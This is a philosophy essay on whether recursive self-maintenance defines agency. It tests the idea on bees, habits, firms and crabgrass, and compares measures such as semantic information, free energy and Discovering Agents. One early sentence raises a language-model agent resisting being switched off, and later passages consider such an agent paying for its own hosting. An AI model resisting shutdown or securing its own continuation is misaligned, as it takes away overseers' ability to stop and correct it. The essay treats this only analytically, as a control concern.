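A system can also maintain itself without any behaviour aimed at doing so, as a flame does. A living cell consists of the processes that maintain it, so self-maintenance is part of what it is. The self-funding program falls between the cell and the simulation. Its running really does depend on its work, but only because of a billing arrangement, and a host could end that dependence by running the program for free, without changing its code.

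The distinction matters for anyone who has to control such systems, because training, instructions or an unfinished task could lead a language-model agent to resist being switched off even if it fails Bickhard's criterion.

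## Honeybees, cities and crabgrass: cases that strain the criterion

A worker honeybee maintains herself, unlike a language-model agent that resists being switched off, but she dies if she stings a mammal. If an agent's norms come from its own upkeep, her sting looks like a malfunction, and so does a person's choice to die for a cause.

### Dying to defend the hive

A honeybee's sting is barbed and lodges in a mammal's elastic skin, so it tears away from her abdomen. Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, describe how the detached sting keeps pumping venom and releasing an alarm pheromone, a scent that draws other bees to the same target. According to *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period*, bumblebees lack the features that make stinging fatal to honeybees.

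*A Tricky Trait* uses the honeybee as an objection to theories that explain function by self-maintenance. It also mentions female octopuses, which starve to death while guarding their eggs, and males of the marsupial *Antechinus*, which build up lethal levels of testosterone trying to breed. It suggests that contributing to fitness may be a better general standard than contributing to upkeep. The problem extends beyond complicated animals to single-celled parasites that kill themselves, which *The Meaning of Death* discusses.

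Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, offer an exact way to judge such acts. They describe an organism's situation by its internal state and its surroundings. In the viable region the organism needs no change in its surroundings to survive, in the precarious region it does, and in the terminal region no change can save it. For each precarious situation, they find the smallest change in the surroundings that would make the organism safe or at least reverse its decline. These changes make up the "normative field". Behaviour follows the norm if its effects point in the same direction as the field, and goes against it if they point in the opposite direction.

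A fatal sting takes a healthy bee from the viable region to the terminal one. This ought to count as a gross violation, but under the definition it doesn't, because the field is zero throughout the viable region and so the sting has nothing to oppose. Barandiaran and Egbert designed the model for a cell that climbs towards food. One could easily add a rule against leaving the viable region, and the sting would then violate the bee's norms.

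One reply is that the criterion identifies agents without specifying what they aim at. Bickhard's definition requires that a bee can keep herself going by switching what she does, but not that every switch serves that end. In one study that Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues review, the bees that joined attacks were 7 to 35 days old, so each had kept herself going for some time before she took the risk.

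This reply seems right, but it gives no standard for judging whether a sting works properly. On Bickhard's account of function, a fatal sting serves no function for the bee, yet nothing in her has broken. If her sting had no barbs and slid out easily, she would survive, but a biologist would call the sting defective. The selected-effects account readily explains this, because it says the barbs are for holding on if selection favoured them for doing so.

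### The colony as the system

Bickhard could judge a honeybee's sting by what it does for the colony. He already holds that functions are relative to a system, so a sting can be functional for the colony even though it kills the bee.

There is good evidence that a colony regulates its own defence. Guards at the entrance detect an intruder, and the alarm pheromone recruits others to attack it. In one study, fewer than 3% of guards stung during a simulated attack, but fewer bees stung if the researchers had removed the guards beforehand. A bee becomes more likely to sting as the pheromone gets stronger, up to a point, and then becomes less likely. A modelling study by Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues suggests that the weak initial response lets a colony stand down quickly after a false alarm. The later decline may preserve the workforce, or it may only mean that bees never met such high concentrations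 and so evolved no response to them.

Other findings also point to control by the colony as a whole. When bees grow up in a foster colony, the colony's genetics affect their stinging more than their own genes do. Winter bees don't sting in response to the pheromone's main component. Most colonies forage less while under attack, although it isn't clear whether foragers become defenders or the colony sends out fewer foragers.

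A honeybee colony has a strong claim to be recursively self-maintenant. It needs a constant supply of food, which its workers collect. It can forage, fight or move its nest, and scents and seasons affect which it does. The machinery that switches between these activities consists largely of bees, and the colony raises new ones to replace those that die, so losing a single worker does it little harm.

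But the bee also maintains herself, so the same act is good by one system's standard and bad by another's. Recursive self-maintenance doesn't explain why she acts for the colony. Evolution does, as *Appetite for self-destruction* explains. Workers typically don't reproduce directly, and selection favours self-sacrifice if it increases their inclusive fitness more than a safer defence would. (Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, with close relatives counting for more.)

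Appealing to a colony also doesn't help with the octopus, which doesn't have one. Treating her lineage as the system that maintains itself would make "self-maintenance" little more than another word for reproduction. *The Meaning of Death* warns that natural selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition within a group usually destroys the benefits of cooperation. This is a reason not to assume that there must be a larger self whenever an individual dies for others, though it doesn't undermine the evidence that a bee colony regulates its defence.

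### Habits with norms of their own

A person who dies for a cause may have no relatives who benefit and may not belong to any group as close-knit as a hive. Some enactivists would look for the person's norms in habits, which also need upkeep. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) treat a habit as a pattern of behaviour that lasts because repeating it makes further repetition more likely. They compare it to a trail across a field, where people's feet keep the grass short and the short grass encourages more people to walk there.

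Their model is a simulated robot. At any moment, the values of its sensors and motors, each scaled from 0 to 1, define a point in what they call sensorimotor space. As the robot moves, its controller leaves "nodes" in this space. A node records a point, how the sensors and motors were changing there, and a weight *w*. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes make its motors change as they did before. The nodes also pull the robot towards familiar states, so it can recover after a disturbance.

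Each node's weight changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*,

where *c* measures how close the robot's present state is to the node. It is 1 at the node itself and falls rapidly towards 0 further away. A node that the robot never revisits loses one unit of weight per unit of time, and a node gains nine while the robot is exactly in its state. To keep its weight, a node needs an average closeness of at least 0.1. The node's influence on the motors is proportional to

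2/(1 + e^(−0.0025*w*)),

which is 1 for a new node with *w* = 0. Without any visits, this falls to one half after about 440 units of time and to 15% after 1,000.

Egbert and Barandiaran trained a two-wheeled robot to approach a light by controlling its motors for 100 units of time, and trained another to avoid the light. They then let the nodes control the motors. Every 50 units they moved each robot to a random place. Both robots continued to behave as trained for longer than unvisited nodes would have stayed effective, because the behaviour kept returning them to the states that reinforced it. In another experiment, they gave a robot 5,000 nodes from random walks and no training. It settled into several repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot moved around the light in a square with rounded corners.

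The light does nothing for either robot, so neither habit is better for its robot than the other. But each habit can succeed or fail at keeping itself going. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can benefit or harm its "host". Smoking is a plausible example of a harmful habit, since it can maintain itself for decades at the expense of the smoker's body.

A single habit in this model is more like a flame than a bacterium, because it keeps itself going without choosing among alternatives. The comparison is loose because, as Egbert and Barandiaran note, the model contains no thermodynamics, and a habit is "dissipative" only in that its traces fade irreversibly unless the robot renews them. They leave open whether one habit is enough for agency or a self-regulating network of habits is needed. In a 2022 follow-up, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, a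 simulated robot switched between several repeated patterns and sometimes returned to an earlier one. Recursive self-maintenance would also require the switching to help keep the patterns going.

Habits don't fully explain self-sacrifice either. Di Paolo describes acquiring habits as acquiring "a way of life", and one might say that a prisoner who dies rather than betray her friends is maintaining hers. But she would lose it whether she betrayed them or died, so maintaining it can't explain why she would prefer to die. The explanation works better if other people will carry on her way of life, as members of a resistance movement might, but then the system is again larger than the individual. It doesn't work for the honeybee, which can't form a habit of stinging mammals because it can sting one only once.

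The better response is to keep the definition of an agent and drop the claim that all of an agent's norms come from its own upkeep. Self-sacrifice shows that an agent's action need not serve its own persistence. But the bee, the octopus and the prisoner all maintained themselves until their sacrifice, so they don't show that something could be an agent without ever maintaining itself.

### Species, cities and firms

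Christensen and Bickhard count species and cities as autonomous systems, along with cells and multicellular organisms. They require an autonomous system to interact with its surroundings as an integrated whole and to do at least some of the work that holds it together. For a species, this work is reproduction. They admit that species may seem a surprising example, and they don't call species agents. But if recursive self-maintenance is enough for agency, any species that has it would be an agent.

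A plant species might have one variety that does well in wet years and another that does well in dry ones. During a drought the second variety becomes more common, and the species survives where the first variety alone might have died out. The species is self-maintaining, like a flame, but not recursively so, although the change resembles switching between processes. The change happens because the wet-weather variety leaves fewer seeds, and leaving seeds is the process that already maintains the species. There is no separate switch that could fail while reproduction continued, as the chemotaxis pathway of *E. coli* can fail while the cell continues to swim. Nothing keeps the wet-weather variety in reserve either, so a long drought could eliminate it, and the species might then die out when the rain returned.

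Cities have a better claim. A city needs food, water and fuel from outside, and its trade helps pay for them. If its reservoirs run low, its water authority can restrict use or buy water elsewhere, and if a bridge cracks, its engineers can close and repair it. The city also trains new engineers. But much of what keeps a city going happens without anyone choosing a response on the city's behalf. When bread runs short, for example, its price rises and bakers make more. Bich and colleagues would call this dynamic stability, because the parts only adjust to one another.

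*Do ecosystems have functions?* argues that unless theories based on self-maintenance explain how homeostasis in living things is special, they would imply that the rivers flowing into and out of a lake have the function of keeping its level steady. *Ecosystem health and malfunctions* deliberately applies this kind of theory to ecosystems. The lake is a fair objection to an account that finds functions wherever something stays constant, but not to the criterion of agency, because although a full lake drains faster than a low one, it doesn't select between processes that maintain it.

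A firm is a harder case because it passes all five questions, as does the company behind a language model. Suppose a bakery chain will close if it can't pay its bills. If sales fall, its manager can cut prices, close a shop or take out a loan, and if an oven breaks, she can replace it. The firm's accounts help her tell one problem from another. If she leaves, the firm uses its revenue to hire a successor, so it also maintains its own switching machinery.

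The manager does the selecting, but it may still be attributable to the firm, just as we attribute to a bacterium the selecting its proteins do. Unlike a protein, the manager is herself an agent, but so is each bee in a colony. A more serious objection is that she may not be acting for the firm's sake. The owners might tell her to close a profitable chain because the land under its shops is worth more than the business. The firm would then be using its own machinery to end itself, which shouldn't disqualify it if a bee isn't disqualified by a fatal sting. If the owners made every decision, however, the selector would arguably be outside the firm.

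Firms count as agents under the criterion, although it was developed for bacteria. This is more a finding than a problem, as long as "agent" doesn't imply having feelings or a point of view. People already say that firms sign contracts, break promises and change their plans. Anyone who thinks agency does imply feelings or a point of view will conclude that recursive self-maintenance isn't sufficient for it, but they should already have doubted that *E. coli* is an agent. The criterion doesn't require counting species as agents, which would be a real problem because a species does nothing that resembles choosing.

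### How many systems are in a field of crabgrass?

Crabgrass spreads by runners, stems that creep along the ground and take root. In an established patch, some runners are alive, some have rotted away and others are still rotting. Bickhard asks how many unities such a field contains, and whether there is any fact of the matter. He asks the same about an aspen grove, where many trees share one root system.

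Bickhard criticizes the enactive definition of an autonomous system, in the version Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo gave in 2007. They define such a system as a precarious network that sustains an identity through "operational closure", meaning that each process in it depends on at least one other.

Suppose the runner between crabgrass clumps A and B has rotted through, while the one between B and C still carries a little sap. Each clump's roots supply its leaves and its leaves feed its roots, so each clump is closed. B and C together are also closed, but so are A and B, even though nothing connects them, because every process in the pair still depends on another process in the pair. As worded, the definition therefore gives too many individuals. It would even allow clump A and a tree on another continent to form a single system.

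A defender of the criterion could require all the parts of a system to be connected, which excludes the distant tree. But the sap between B and C is drying up gradually, and there may be no exact moment when one plant becomes two.

Bickhard thinks his own account avoids the problem because it relies on thermodynamic conditions instead of closure. The grass takes in light and water, which keeps it far from equilibrium however many plants we count. This is a good answer to the question of whether the grass maintains itself, because every sensible way of dividing the field gives the same result.

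Other questions do depend on whether B and C are one system or two. Suppose B is short of water and C sends it some through the runner. If they are one system, it is maintaining itself, but if they are two, C is helping another system, perhaps to its own detriment. Recursive self-maintenance requires that a system's selections help maintain that same system, so Bickhard still needs to know what the system is.

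Bickhard's earlier work with Christensen used a system's overall cohesion to decide whether its processes are useful. They illustrated cohesion with a split rock and a split cell, and crabgrass resembles both. Like the rock, a patch can be divided into two that both persist, but each has to keep working to stay alive, as a cell does. If there is no fact about which clumps cohere, then on the earlier account there is no fact about which system a flow of water is useful to. By 2016 Bickhard was emphasizing thermodynamic conditions, but these don't settle whose persistence is at issue when two clumps share water, so his process view leaves this problem unsolved.

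Barandiaran and Egbert also leave open what it means for an organization to persist "as a unity", and suggest that researchers could sometimes determine a system's limits by experiment. For example, an experimenter could cut the crabgrass runner between B and C. If each clump went on responding to its surroundings as before, it would be reasonable to count them as two systems. If C had been adjusting its water use to B's needs and the cut prevented this, the two clumps had been acting at least partly as one system.

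This test could give an intermediate answer for a half-rotted runner. Self-maintenance therefore doesn't require a sharp boundary, and agency probably doesn't either. But there must be enough unity to say that the same system both selects and benefits, and an old patch of crabgrass may not have it.

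## How other definitions and tests sort the same cases

An experimenter could cut a runner to help decide how many systems a patch of crabgrass contains. The experimenter can then test whether one of those systems is recursively self-maintenant by disabling its switch and leaving intact the processes that the switch selects between. If the system then perishes sooner when conditions change, the switching was helping to maintain it.

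### Blocking the switch

The imaginary system with processes A and B, whose conditions alternate every 30 minutes, shows how the test would work. It survives indefinitely with a working switch but dies at minute 50 if the switch is stuck on A. The experimenter should also jam the switch on A in some systems that stay in condition 1. These should survive, since A is the right process for condition 1. If they died too, the experimenter would have broken something the system needs in any conditions.

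Scrambling the switch's input is gentler, because every part keeps working. Suppose the switch gets a random signal that has an even chance of being right in each 30-minute period. The system survives each period when the signal is right and runs out of energy 20 minutes into the first wrong one. On average it survives one full period first, so its average life is again 50 minutes.

A false signal should change about as often as the true one. If it changed at random every minute, the system would usually last for weeks, for the same reason that it could survive by blindly alternating between A and B.

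Biologists have already done part of this test on *E. coli*, since they have mutants that swim but can't steer. To complete it, they would compare how long mutants and normal cells survive where food is patchy, and again in well-stirred broth, where steering doesn't help. For the simulated protocell, a programmer could replace the link between C and tumbling with a fixed probability. Disabling a thermostat makes the house cold but doesn't shorten the thermostat's life. The test can't be run on a flame, because a flame has no switch to disable.

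The test applies to each switch separately. A honeybee that couldn't respond to the alarm pheromone might well live longer, but one that couldn't switch between feeding and flying would not.

To run the test, an observer must know what the system is, what would count as its ceasing to exist, which processes keep it going and which part selects among them. The observer also needs a realistic range of conditions and enough time for them to change. Even then, the result can mislead. Blocking the main switch may make no difference because a backup takes over. The block may also cause other damage that matters only when conditions change, such as reducing how much energy the system can store.

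López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a six-step procedure that would catch some of these mistakes. They designed it to test for closure of constraints, but most of it applies here:

1. State the system's boundary, the period of interest and what counts as viability.
2. Separate lasting constraints from the faster processes they channel.
3. Map which parts produce, repair or adjust which others, including any help from outside.
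4. Disturb each constraint, with controls for general damage.
5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores or replaces it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and time scales.

The fifth step distinguishes the weaker and stronger versions of the question about switching machinery. If an experimenter removed most of a cell's lac repressor, the cell would make more, but a robot vacuum cleaner with a broken sensor would stay broken until a technician repaired it. The procedure is a plan for experiments, and López-Díaz and Gershenson present no results from it.

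### What information is worth to a system

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a more general way to measure how much a system's persistence depends on its fit with its surroundings. They call information "semantic", or meaningful, if the system needs it to continue existing. Their method compares what happens to a system with what would happen if someone scrambled its relation to its environment.

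They first need a number for how well a system is persisting. They use Shannon entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible states. If a system is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, its entropy is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* at some later time τ, its viability is the negative of the entropy:

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

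Kolchinsky and Wolpert make this choice because only a tiny proportion of the ways to arrange a living thing's atoms would leave it alive. For *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one arrangement in 2⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the cell's entropy is high, its probability is spread over so many arrangements that hardly any can fall on the living ones. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but not sufficient. A frozen corpse can have low entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that both a human and a rhinoceros do, so turning one into the other might not change the measure.

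The next step is to scramble the relation between the system's starting state, *x*₀, and the environment's, *y*₀, by replacing their joint probability *p*(*x*₀, *y*₀) with *p*(*x*₀)*p*(*y*₀). Each state remains as probable as before, but the system's state no longer gives any information about the environment's. The system and environment then evolve under their usual laws. The value of the information is the viability in the actual case minus the viability in the scrambled one.

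Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or right of a pond. A creature has an internal state that matches the correct side, and it goes to the side that state indicates. If it finds food, it survives in one of 4 equally likely states, which is 2 bits of entropy. If it doesn't, it dies and decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states, which is 10 bits.

| | Chance of finding food | Entropy at the end | Viability |
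|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 2 bits | −2 |
| Scrambled | ½ | 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 7 bits | −7 |

The extra 1 bit in the scrambled case comes from uncertainty about whether the creature is alive or dead. The information raises viability by 5 bits, from −7 to −2. The creature had only 1 bit of information about the pond, so the gain is 5 bits of viability per bit of information.

Some of a system's information may not be useful. In a model by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with exact information about the food's location. This takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat from one place away, so it makes no difference which of the three middle places has the food. Removing the distinction between those three places leaves viability unchanged and reduces the information to about 1.37 bits, so this is the amount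 of semantic information. Scrambling all the information reduces viability by 22.1 bits.

The measure gives sensible results for several other cases. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean makes little difference over the next hour, but a bird that has hidden food for the winter is much worse off in an unfamiliar forest. The value would be negative for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it, because the bacterium would do better with its information scrambled.

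### Fit without switching

A system can have a high value of information without switching between processes. Suppose white hares lived on snow and brown ones in woodland, and each hare kept the same coat all its life. Scrambling the match between hares and habitats would let predators catch many more of them, so the information in their coats would have a high value. But a hare whose coat never changes isn't selecting between coats. The measure counts a good fit with the surroundings whether the system is *adaptive* in Bickhard's sense or only *adapted*.

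Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer another version for information that a system acquires over time, as a swimming bacterium does. It uses transfer entropy, *I*(*Y*ₜ; *X*ₜ₊₁ | *X*ₜ), which measures how much the environment's present state (*Y*) improves a prediction of the system's next state (*X*) when the system's present state is already known. Full scrambling replaces the environment's influence at each step with an average, so the system's next state depends only on its present one.

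This resembles scrambling the input to a switch, but it affects everything the surroundings do to the system. Suppose someone lights many candles in jars, half of which have no oxygen, and a flame without oxygen goes out within a minute. After five minutes, half the candles are still burning. Averaging out the influence of the jars gives every surviving flame an even chance of going out each minute, whichever jar it is in, so only 1 in 32 is still burning after five minutes. If a burning candle has 2 bits of entropy and an extinguished one has 10, as in the pond example, the averaging raises the total entropy from 7 bits to about 9.95. The flames' "information" about oxygen is therefore worth nearly 3 bits, although a flame has nothing that selects.

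This is because the method doesn't divide a system into sensors and the parts they control. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as an advantage, because such divisions can be difficult or impossible to make. It also lets them use the same measure for a rock and a bird. But to find out whether switching helps a system last, an experimenter has to scramble what reaches the switch and leave everything else alone, including the supply of food or oxygen.

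An experimenter could combine the two methods by keeping the comparison of viabilities and narrowing the intervention. They could also replace entropy with the probability that the system is still in a viable state, an alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss. This avoids the frozen corpse problem but requires specifying which states are viable, and nobody can list them for *E. coli*.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has semantic information. This makes agency a matter of degree, which is consistent with Bickhard's scale of autonomy. An observer has to choose where the system ends, how long to follow it and which starting conditions to consider. As future work, they propose searching for the choices that maximize the measure, so that agents could be identified from the physics alone. The examples of the hares and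 candles suggest that this search would also find systems that merely fit their surroundings.

### The free-energy account

Entropy is also central to the free-energy account, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain and then extended to living things in general. The account starts from the observation that anything that lasts spends most of its time in a small range of states. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. The "surprise" of a sensory state *s* is −log₂ *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of that state for a system of this kind. A state with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The average surprise is the entropy of the sensory states, so a system that avoids surprising states keeps this entropy low.

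Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, because one would have to consider every hidden cause *h* that could have produced the sensory state. Free energy is a more manageable quantity. It uses an approximate guess *q*(*h*) about the causes:

*F* = −log₂ *p*(*s*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities of the causes given *s*. Since *D* is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. A system can lower it by improving the guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting to bring about less surprising sensory states. Together these make up active inference.

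The broad form of the account also covers systems that don't calculate anything. It requires only a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables such that, once we know their values, the inside and outside of the system give no further information about each other. We can then describe the inside as if it contained a guess about the outside.

López-Díaz and Gershenson object that this is too broad to identify agents, because it may fit pendulums, power grids and candles as well as organisms. They also argue that a Markov blanket can't explain a living boundary, because a cell builds and repairs its membrane, whereas a blanket is a pattern of statistical dependence in a model of the cell. In their view, one must find out what maintains the organization before using active inference to describe how it behaves.

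This objection doesn't refute the mathematics, and a principle can be useful in physics because it covers so much. Some defenders also reserve agency for systems that act on predictions of what their actions will bring about. That seems a better definition, but bacteria and candles both lower free energy, so only the requirement of prediction could separate them.

### Definitions based on upkeep

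Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition is closer to Bickhard's. Its three conditions (individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry) together define an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

Asymmetry is the condition that adds most to recursive self-maintenance. A current may carry a cell to a patch of sugar, which helps the cell, but the cell hasn't acted. It does act when it keeps swimming in the same direction because its receptors detect more sugar, since its own organization then regulates what it will encounter next.

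The individuality condition is also stricter than anything Bickhard requires. The system must sustain itself as something distinct, which excludes a robot whose body and controller would last even if it did nothing. The simulated protocell is harder to classify, since its metabolism sustains itself but its programmers supplied its membrane.

López-Díaz and Gershenson group this definition with Ashby's work, among views that identify agency with "robust goal-directedness or adaptive self-stabilization". They call persistence and return to an attractor "too permissive as sufficient conditions". An attractor is a state or pattern that a system tends towards, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell may all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

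They are right about attractors, but the charge is unfair to the 2009 definition. A marble that returns to the bottom of the bowl doesn't sustain itself or have norms of its own, so it fails the first two of its three conditions. The charge doesn't apply to Bickhard's criterion either, because the marble has only one way of returning, and returning doesn't keep it in existence.

López-Díaz and Gershenson's own theory separates four properties:

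| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system produces and maintains the constraints it depends on |
| Goal-directedness | Its organization favours changes that keep it viable |
| Agency | Its internal organization adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | It can change which variables and actions are relevant to it |

They regard recursive self-maintenance as close to their own account of agency, but they criticise Bickhard for being rather vague about how a system makes and maintains the sensors and other parts that do the selecting. The criticism is fair, since he requires only that the switching machinery be stable enough.

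They propose a semantic closure index to measure what he leaves out. A system's "interpreters" are the parts that connect signals to responses, and the index is the proportion of them that work and that the system itself makes or maintains. Each interpreter is weighted by how much it matters for viability. If a robot has three interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and can replace only the last, its index is 2/10, or 0.2. A cell that makes all its own receptors and signalling proteins would score 1.

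The anticipation requirement is harder to apply. An internal variable counts as evidence of anticipation only if it helps predict the system's future viability and disrupting it impairs actions that keep the system viable. The methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors might qualify, because they reflect recent concentrations, and a cell that has just met more attractant is likely to meet still more if it continues. If this is enough, the requirement adds little to Bickhard's for a system that makes its own switch. If anticipation has to involve revising how signals lead to actions, a single bacterium may not be an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't score *E. coli* on their measures.

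### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of agency from machine learning that doesn't mention self-maintenance. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions began to have different effects. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly blocks water well, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit counts as an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

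Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The mouse then gets the cheese only 30% of the time when it chooses right. A mouse that learns this over many trials will start choosing left, which shows that the choice depends on its effects. The experimenter has to change the odds for a series of trials, because a single unexpected slip would give the mouse no chance to adapt.

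Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents in a causal model. The model has ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice and position, and "mechanism" variables that represent how each ordinary variable depends on the others. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. Two further checks identify the agent's goal. If being on the right no longer affected whether the mouse got cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, because position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affected anything, its rule for choosing should stop responding to where the cheese is.

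Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning the cooler on when the room gets cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, the definition counts the training process in machine learning as an agent, but generally not the learned policy once training is over.

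*E. coli* resembles the thermostat in this respect. If an experimenter replaces aspartate with α-methylaspartate, the cell still swims up the gradient, though this no longer brings it food. Natural selection might change the response over many generations, so the bacterium together with its evolution could count as an agent.

By contrast, the homeostat seems to pass. When Ashby reversed a connection, so that the current pushed the magnet the wrong way, the machine stepped through new settings until the magnet settled. But it might fail the check on actions that have no effect. If someone held a magnet beyond its limit by hand, the relay would keep the switch stepping through settings, none of which could help. An animal in a trap may also struggle uselessly, so it seems harsh to deny that something is an agent because it fails this check.

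This definition classifies *E. coli* and the homeostat almost the opposite way from how Bickhard would, because the bacterium maintains itself with a fixed set of responses, while the homeostat changes its responses without affecting whether it lasts. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will find a way round an obstacle has good reason to prefer this definition, but it doesn't explain why anything should count as an obstacle for the machine itself.

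*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also objects that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer where a degree would be more suitable, and that it is too theoretical to use in practice. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a goal.

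### Rules that change

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) also look for systems whose responses can change, but they examine a system's internal rule rather than its success. They propose three classes. Let *I* be a system's input and *R* its output, leaving out random noise.

| Class | Rule | Example |
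|---|---|---|
| I: reactive | *R* = α*I*, where α doesn't depend on *I* | A simple resistor |
| II: has memory | *R* = *T*[*I*], where *T* is a fixed transformation that can involve past inputs | A memristor, whose resistance depends on earlier voltages |
| III: adaptive | *R* = *T*[*I*], but *T* changes according to the system's own earlier outputs | A memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity |

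Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient, so their hierarchy can only rule systems out. The homeostat belongs in Class III because a magnet that moves too far changes the settings that govern its later movements. It still wouldn't be an agent on an account like Bickhard's, because nothing it does helps it last.

The thermostat is hard to place. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control means switching fully on and off. In Class I, one should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise. But one can't tell from a heater being on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. Their simulation of a thermostat avoids this difficulty only because its switch runs on a fixed timer, whereas a useful thermostat's switch must respond to the input.

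The line between Classes II and III is a more serious problem. The adaptive memristor has a fast internal state and slower settings for its sensitivity. If we count those settings as internal states too, the device follows one fixed rule for all its states, which would put it in Class II. Similarly, in *E. coli*, CheA's activity affects CheB, and CheB changes the receptors that control CheA, so we can describe the cell either as changing its rule or as following a fixed rule with a memory. As with constraints, the classification depends partly on which changes a modeller treats as slow.

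Kagan and colleagues are right that outward behaviour can be misleading about what produces it. But anyone who uses their hierarchy to exclude a system should first check whether the system would qualify under another reasonable description.

### The cases compared

The table compares four definitions. A question mark means the entry is open to dispute. "Robot" means a self-charging robot, such as one of Walter's tortoises with a working charger. The free-energy column uses the broad form of that account. The column on changed effects covers each system by itself, without its designers or its evolution.

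| System | Recursive self-maintenance | 2009 definition | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Homeostat | No | No | Yes? | Yes |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Simulated protocell | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes |
| Robot | Yes? | No | No | Yes |
| Language-model agent | No? | No | Yes? | Yes? |
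| City | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes |

The protocell's entry for changed effects depends on what we count as its policy. If a poison makes one food useless, the cell leaves that food, so its movements adapt to the food's new effect. But the rule linking C to tumbling stays the same. If a programmer swapped the two movements' effects, so that tumbling carried the cell away and running kept it in place, a well-fed cell would leave its food and a hungry one would stay where it was starving. *E. coli* has the same weakness, although it can change its enzymes when its food changes.

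The robot qualifies under Bickhard's definition only if we take the system to be its running activity and if it doesn't matter who built the switch. The 2009 definition requires more of the robot's organization to depend on what the robot does. The third definition excludes a tortoise for an unrelated reason, its inability to learn. If someone crossed its wires so that it turned away from the light it needed, it would keep turning away until its battery ran out. Adding a learning program would make the robot an agent under that definition without changing how much of it needs upkeep.

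A language-model agent is a doubtful case of self-maintenance because such a program might pay for its own hosting. Whether it adapts is also unclear. Its weights are frozen, as in any policy after training, but its notes and the results of earlier commands can change what it does. If a command that used to save files begins to delete them, the agent may read the error and try another command. The agent counts as adaptive only if its policy includes the notes as well as the weights. It is a doubtful case under the free-energy definition because a programming agent normally stops when its task is complete, so it may never settle into a lasting range of states.

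A city responds when the effects of its actions change, because its officials do. If a higher water charge no longer reduced use, they could introduce rationing. But anyone who attributes that response to the city has to explain why it doesn't belong only to the officials, and the same problem affects the city's other entries. Blocking the switch might help. If the water authority stopped receiving reservoir readings but its staff could otherwise work as usual, a drought would show how much the city's survival depended on using those readings to choose what to do. Residents might also notice the falling water and start saving it on their own. The city would then have another way to respond, and the experimenter would have blocked only one of its switches.
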